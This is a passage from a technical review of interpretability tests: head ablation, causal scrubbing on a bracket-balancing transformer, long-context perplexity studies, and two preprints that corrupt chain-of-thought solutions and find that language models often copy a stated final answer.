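Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed only 2 to 7 per cent. The model has 384 heads, so a small fraction of them accounted for most of the effect. The single-head result is less impressive than it looks, because the count effect there was only 0.24 to begin with.

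The last token was the same in every prompt, and the nearest B or C was more than 50 tokens away, but the heads' outputs at the last position carried most of the count effect. Treating an intervention on the hidden state at that position as a test of the last token would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

The researchers also tested whether the same heads matter in ordinary language. They gave the model sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", each supporting one of two states, and the model had to say whether one state had more support than the other. When they set eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts to zero, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads. This is good evidence that the heads do more than process artificial symbols, though most of the model's accuracy didn't depend on them.

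The symbol experiments have several limitations. Except in the random order, each count had only one possible prompt, so repeating the test couldn't show how results vary between prompts. Changing the counts also changed which positions held a B, and order alone could move the logit difference by 0.3 to 1.8. The search began by testing heads one at a time, so it could miss heads that can stand in for one another, which is Mueller's overdetermination objection. Finally, the rest of the model kept running during every intervention, so the results don't show that the chosen heads could produce the effect alone.

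### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an existing, detailed explanation of a classifier by replacing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant. It replaces hidden activations with those from other inputs, chosen at random from the ones that should preserve the model's behaviour if the explanation is right.

One of its test cases was a small transformer that classified strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model had three layers with two attention heads each and no causal mask, and its label came from the start symbol. According to the researchers' explanation, two heads checked whether the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a third checked that no opening bracket was left unclosed.

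For the balanced string (()), causal scrubbing can take the first two heads' outputs from ())( because that string also starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds. It can take the third head's output from ())) because that string also leaves no opening bracket unclosed. Both replacement strings are unbalanced, but if the explanation is right, the model should still answer "balanced". Prefix randomisation also uses random replacements, but it gives one altered string to the whole model, whereas causal scrubbing gives different strings to different parts.

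The loss was almost 0 for the original model and 4.30 when the researchers shuffled its outputs between strings. They defined these values as 100 and 0 per cent "loss recovered". An explanation in which the first two heads checked only for equal numbers recovered 88 per cent. Adding the check for an opening bracket raised this to 93 per cent, while a much more detailed explanation recovered only 72 per cent.

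These percentages are hard to interpret. About 26 per cent of the test strings were balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent would have a loss of about 0.57. On the researchers' scale, that is 87 per cent of the loss recovered. The detailed explanation had a higher loss, 1.22. The comparison is harsh, because the classifier is very confident and loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Even so, a contributor to the research wrote in a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing* that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret its numbers.

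*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on simple artificial programs whose workings were known and found that it can accept a false explanation. In one example, the correct label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, but the program returns the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The false explanation is that the program returns the second bit. Scrubbing keeps the second bit and redraws the first. The program is still wrong half the time, so the explanation appears to recover all the loss.

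This mistake is visible in the change rate: redrawing the first bit changes the program's output in half the trials, which could not happen if the output depended only on the second bit. The changes don't show up in the average loss because some correct an error and others introduce one.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also criticises the method because it cannot distinguish explanations that give the same output for every input. A reply to the post points out that this depends on how detailed the explanation is. Scrubbing can reject an explanation that lists the steps of a sorting method if the model sorts in a different way. For even pairs, scrubbing could likewise test the claim that a particular hidden state holds the number of switches so far.

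## The same tests on language models

A language model predicts the next token, whereas the classifiers discussed so far give a whole string one label. The language models in this section have between 490 million and 32 billion parameters, far more than those classifiers, so their results do not carry over directly. However, researchers have changed the beginnings and ends of these models' inputs on a large scale and found several ways in which such tests can mislead. The same problems can arise with a small classifier.

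### How far back the context matters

The usual measure is perplexity. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 50 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied LSTMs trained on news and Wikipedia articles. When the models could see only the last 150 to 250 tokens, perplexity was about 1 per cent higher than with all the preceding text. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing them with random text of the same length raised perplexity. So the LSTMs used which distant words appeared but hardly used their order. Khandelwal and colleagues note that the measured losses in performance are upper bounds, because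 the models had never trained on altered text. Retraining, as in O'Connor and Andreas's experiments, would probably reduce them.

Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, ran similar tests on a transformer with 490 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens of a book. They shuffled the distant tokens or replaced them with a passage from another book. Average perplexity barely changed as long as the last 2,000 tokens stayed intact.

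Perplexity rose more for infrequent tokens, about 9 per cent of those tested. Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about how much. In a caption they write that altering up to 6,000 distant tokens raises the perplexity of these tokens, but in the text they call the effect minimal if the last 2,000 tokens are intact.

The average loss can barely change even when a few predictions depend completely on a distant token. In one of their examples, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V" of a novel, and the previous heading, "Chapter IV", was 2,300 tokens back. Changing that heading to "Chapter V" raised the loss on the predicted "V" by more than 10. If only one token in 1,000 were affected this strongly, the average loss would rise by about 0.01 and perplexity by about 1 per cent.

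Perplexity can also make a model seem to use distant text when it doesn't. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on sequences of random tokens, which have no meaningful order. As the models saw more of the sequence, perplexity fell at about the same rate as on real text.

Barenholtz corrects for this with a shuffled baseline. The procedure reveals the preceding text step by step and measures how much each additional token lowers perplexity. It then repeats the measurement with all the revealed words in random order and subtracts the second result from the first. The difference, P(d), is the benefit of correct word order at a distance of d tokens. In ten collections of text from six language families, P(d) fell roughly in proportion to 1/d and was still positive at nearly 1,000 tokens.

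A single shuffle might happen to be unusually helpful or harmful, so Barenholtz also averaged 20 shuffles per target on a smaller sample. The average rate of decline was the same and the fits were more stable, but some of the variation between collections was noise from the shuffling.

On random tokens P(d) was close to zero, which shows that the subtraction removes the effect of length. But shuffling random tokens only produces more random tokens, so this control can't show whether shuffled prose makes predictions worse simply because the models have rarely seen anything like it.

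The positive values at long distances also don't contradict the LSTM results. The two studies used different models, and Barenholtz shuffled all the visible text, including the words just before the target, while Khandelwal and colleagues left the nearest 50 tokens in order.

### Corrupting a chain of reasoning

Language models solve arithmetic problems much better if they write out intermediate steps first, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. To find out which steps the answer depends on, researchers give a model a worked solution with errors in some of the steps and check whether its answer changes. If errors near the end change the answer most often, this suggests but does not prove that the last steps matter most.

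Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that this conclusion can be an artefact of the format. The experiments use GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems whose worked solutions typically end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operations and adding 1 to numbers. Corrupting the last third also replaces the stated answer with a wrong one.

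The test was then repeated on solutions without the answer line. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters.

| Corrupted part | With answer line (100 examples) | Without answer line (300 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

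Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points with the answer line included, but by only 4 points without it. Without the answer line, corrupting the middle third had the largest effect. Most of the apparent importance of the last steps therefore came from the answer line, the one sentence that stated the result.

Garcia describes the comparison as based on 300 matched examples, but the detailed results list only 100 for the first figure. The reported p-value of 0.022 applies only to the drop of 4 points, not to the difference between the two formats. Neither problem threatens the main result, because the 95 per cent intervals are far apart, at 67 to 84 points with the answer line and 0.8 to 7.2 points without it. The claimed 19-fold reduction is imprecise, though, since dividing the ends of the two intervals gives anything from about 9-fold to 105-fold.

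The small drop in accuracy also understates how often corruption changed whether an answer was correct. Without the answer line, corrupting the last third made 18 correct answers wrong and 6 wrong answers correct. Together these are 8 per cent of the examples, twice the drop in accuracy.

Removing the answer line caused problems in other models. When Garcia replaced it with the filler "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B added a minus sign to 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral filler largely fixed this, but accuracy before any corruption was still only 27.3 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent with the answer line. Corrupting the last third then raised accuracy by 11.7 points, probably because it damaged the filler.

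To get around this, Garcia looked only at the 76 problems out of 300 that the 7B model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the answer line and by 10.5 points without it. The gap is again very large, but the figures may not apply to the other 224 problems, because the model could solve these 76 without the answer line.

A second set of 60 artificial problems gave the opposite pattern. Their solutions define the relevant quantities at the beginning and never state the final answer. Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, got 80 per cent right with intact solutions, 70 per cent with the last third corrupted and 3.3 per cent with the first third corrupted.

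Garcia concludes that these tests find where the answer is written. The artificial problems don't quite support this, because their first third contains the quantities needed for the answer, not the answer itself. A simpler explanation for both sets is that corruption does the most damage where it destroys information the model can't easily get from the rest of the text.

### A wrong answer after correct reasoning

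A further experiment varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 examples for each combination. These are the percentages of correct answers from Qwen 2.5-3B:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The answer line clearly has the larger effect. Garcia's further claim that corrupting the steps makes little difference holds only in the first column, where the answer line is enough by itself to determine the label. In the second column, correct steps raise accuracy from 2 to 40 per cent. An experimenter who tested only solutions with a correct answer line would miss nearly all of this effect.

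In the conflicting-answer test, every step is correct but the last line states a wrong answer. The main measure is how often the model repeats that wrong answer.

| Model | Examples | Correct answer | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 93% | 6% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 39% | 30% |
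| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 94% | 1% |

The 100 per cent repetition rate for Qwen 2.5-7B includes answers that differ only by a minus sign, such as −260 for 260. If these don't count as repetitions, the rate falls to 30 per cent, although the model still never gives the correct answer. The table also mixes results from two versions of the test, one with a more strongly worded final line. On the milder version, the rates for the Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were 59, 6 and 1 per cent.

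Larger models therefore seem to give the wrong answer less often, but size can't be the only factor, since the three 14B models range from 6 to 48 per cent. The 32B model gave it in one example out of 100, so its true rate could be as high as about 5 per cent.

The position of the wrong answer matters too. When Garcia moved it from the end of the solution to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it in 2 per cent of 100 examples instead of 59 per cent. In another control, Garcia replaced the wrong answer at the end with a sentence containing no number, and the rate fell to zero. Garcia takes this as evidence that the content of the last line matters and not its position. However, the model can hardly repeat a wrong answer that the text no longer states, so this control is weak evidence about position.

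Training models to follow instructions, which developers do after the initial training, is probably not the main reason they repeat a stated answer that contradicts the steps before it. Such training could teach a model to trust stated answers, but Garcia found that a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without it repeated the wrong answer even more often, in 90 per cent of 100 examples. The model may have learned instead that writers tend to repeat a result once they have stated it.

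The steps can still be useful when a model writes them itself. Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write solutions to 200 problems, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. It was right 2 per cent of the time after the first step, 27 per cent after the third and 56 per cent after the whole solution. So the model usually couldn't give the answer until it had written most of the steps. Yet when it was later given its own correct solutions with a wrong answer line attached, it repeated the wrong answer 69 per cent of the time.

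### Larger models and three proposed controls

In Qwen 2.5-14B, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 17 points with the answer line and by 2 points without it. The format still matters, but much less than in the 3B model. With 100 examples, a drop of 2 points is a net change of two answers, so Garcia's claim that the effect is 8.5 times larger with the line is very uncertain.

For Qwen 2.5-32B, accuracy without the answer line was 100 per cent, and no corruption lowered it by more than 2 points. Garcia concludes that the format's effect has disappeared at this size. But the reported corruption results for this model cover only solutions without the answer line, so they can't be compared with results for solutions that include it. The conflicting-answer test does suggest that the line has little influence on this model.

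Qwen3-8B shows the reverse of the pattern in the 3B model, although Garcia counts it as a replication. With the answer line, corrupting any third left its accuracy at 100 per cent. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, so the last steps mattered slightly more.

Garcia proposes three controls for future studies:

1. Give the model the question without the worked solution. If it does about as well, corrupting the solution can't show which steps matter, because the model may not need any of them.
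2. Record where the solutions state the final answer, and whether it is always in the same place.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

If the answer is always in the same place, the experimenter should also repeat the test with the answer's position varied, because the three controls only show that there may be a problem.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Its central result is convincing for the smaller Qwen 2.5 models, because the effects are far larger than the sampling error and two different kinds of experiment support it. The claims about how the effects change with model size are much less certain, because they rest on a few models, only one of which has 32 billion parameters, and often on just 100 examples.

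### Replacing the final number or removing it

In *The Readout Shortcut*, another single-author preprint, Liu (2026) studied smaller models on the same school-level problems. The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, which have roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. Liu started each reply with a worked solution and a marker that introduces the final answer, then let the model write only the answer.

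The first experiment changed the numbers in the solution. When Liu corrupted all of them, Qwen's accuracy was 7.9 per cent. When Liu kept the correct answer and corrupted only the other numbers, accuracy was 100 per cent, the same as with the intact solution. Llama's results were similar. Gemma's accuracy was only 60.4 per cent with the intact solution, so its results are harder to interpret.

This seems to show that the models ignore the intermediate steps, but they could have copied the correct answer from the text in both of the last two conditions. Liu therefore tested one version that replaced the answer with a wrong number wherever it occurred, and another that cut the text off before the answer first occurred, which kept about 80 per cent of the tokens.

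| Text before the answer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted steps, no correct answer | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a closing sentence without a number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |
| No reasoning text | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

All these percentages cover only the problems that each model had solved with the intact solution, about 200 to 330 per model, so they do not measure accuracy on GSM8K as a whole.

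The two ways of removing the answer lead to opposite conclusions about the earlier steps. With a wrong number at the end, Qwen's accuracy was 7.6 per cent with correct steps and 7.3 per cent with corrupted steps, so the steps seem to make no difference. When the end was cut off, accuracy was 39.9 per cent with correct steps and 10.6 per cent with no steps, so correct steps raised accuracy by about 29 points.

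Both results are right. The first shows whether the earlier text affects the output when a stated answer follows it, and the second shows whether it does when nothing follows it. The same thing can happen in a small classifier. A hypothetical one reads seven bits and then a last token that is 0, 1 or blank. If the last token is a bit, the classifier returns that bit. If it is blank, the classifier returns the parity of the first seven bits.

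| Last token | Change rate when flipping it to the other bit | Change rate when randomising the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blank | – | 1/2 |

An experimenter who only flips the final bit would conclude that this classifier ignores its prefix. Randomising the prefix while the final token is blank shows that the classifier does use it. As with mask tokens, this test works only if the training data contained blanks.

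Cutting off the text also makes it shorter and ends it abruptly, which is why Liu added the version with a closing sentence. The closing sentence made little difference for Llama and raised Qwen's accuracy by about 6 points. It raised Gemma's accuracy from 5.8 to 21.3 per cent, which means that much of Gemma's failure on the cut texts came from the missing ending rather than a lack of useful information.

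In 237 of Qwen's 308 problems, a single operation on two numbers from the last sentence remaining after the cut gives the correct answer. Qwen solved 45.1 per cent of these and 22.5 per cent of the other 71. Cutting the text before the answer therefore shows that Qwen can use the earlier text, but most of its successes may have required only the last calculation.

### Position and wording

One of the paper's controls shows that Liu's summary, that the models copy whichever number comes last, is too simple. In this control, Liu left the correct solution intact and added a wrong number after it, using four different wordings. The table shows how often the models gave that wrong number as their answer.

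| Wording around the wrong number X | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "the answer is X" | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "should be X" | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| X alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| "Note: X" | 20.6% | 33.9% |

X was always in the last position, so position alone can't explain the copying. The models are much more likely to copy a number if the words around it present it as the answer.

The position of the correct answer still affects accuracy. Liu moved the step containing the answer to different places and shuffled the other steps. Qwen's accuracy was 61.4 per cent with this step at the beginning, 68.5 per cent with it three-quarters of the way through and 99.2 per cent with it at the end. A gradual preference for recent text would not explain such a sudden jump at the end.

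The kind of wrong number also matters. When it was a subtotal from earlier in the same solution, Qwen copied it 86 per cent of the time but Llama only 25 per cent. Gemma copied wrong numbers 12 to 19 per cent of the time, counting only the 196 problems where the added text didn't already disrupt its answers.

With a larger vocabulary, one replacement for the final token may change the label on most inputs and another on only a few. An experimenter who tries a single replacement can easily mistake its effect for the effect of the position.

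Liu also let the models write their own solutions to 500 problems. Their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning about 97 per cent of the time, and 90 to 96 per cent of the time when the answer was wrong. Liu treats this as further evidence of copying, but a model that makes a mistake, writes down the wrong result and then gives it as the answer would produce the same match. The experiments with altered text are much stronger evidence because they change the last number without changing the steps.

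Switching off the five attention heads in Llama that attended most to the answer lowered its accuracy from 99 to 79 per cent, while switching off five random heads had no effect. In Qwen, switching off the top five made almost no difference. Its accuracy was still 85.5 per cent with 14 heads off but fell to 22 per cent with 20 off, an effect that testing heads one at a time would have almost entirely missed.

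If the models rely on copying a final number, the order of the steps should matter more in problems that don't end with a number. Liu tested this on logic puzzles with three lettered options. Shuffling the steps lowered Qwen's accuracy from 89.5 to 39.5 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. On the arithmetic problems, Qwen had kept about 68 per cent of the benefit of the reasoning text after shuffling. These results match the prediction, but the puzzles also require a different kind of reasoning, so the missing number may not be the only reason for the difference.

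The two preprints report different results for Qwen2.5-7B. Liu found that it copied a wrong final number only 9.5 per cent of the time, and concluded that models of this size begin to reject wrong answers. Garcia found that it repeated the wrong answer in 59 per cent of examples on the milder version of the conflicting-answer test. Liu's main version of the test keeps the sentence with the correct answer just before the wrong one, while Garcia replaces that sentence. The prompts also differ. Either difference could explain the gap. Running both versions on the same problems with the same prompt would be a direct test.
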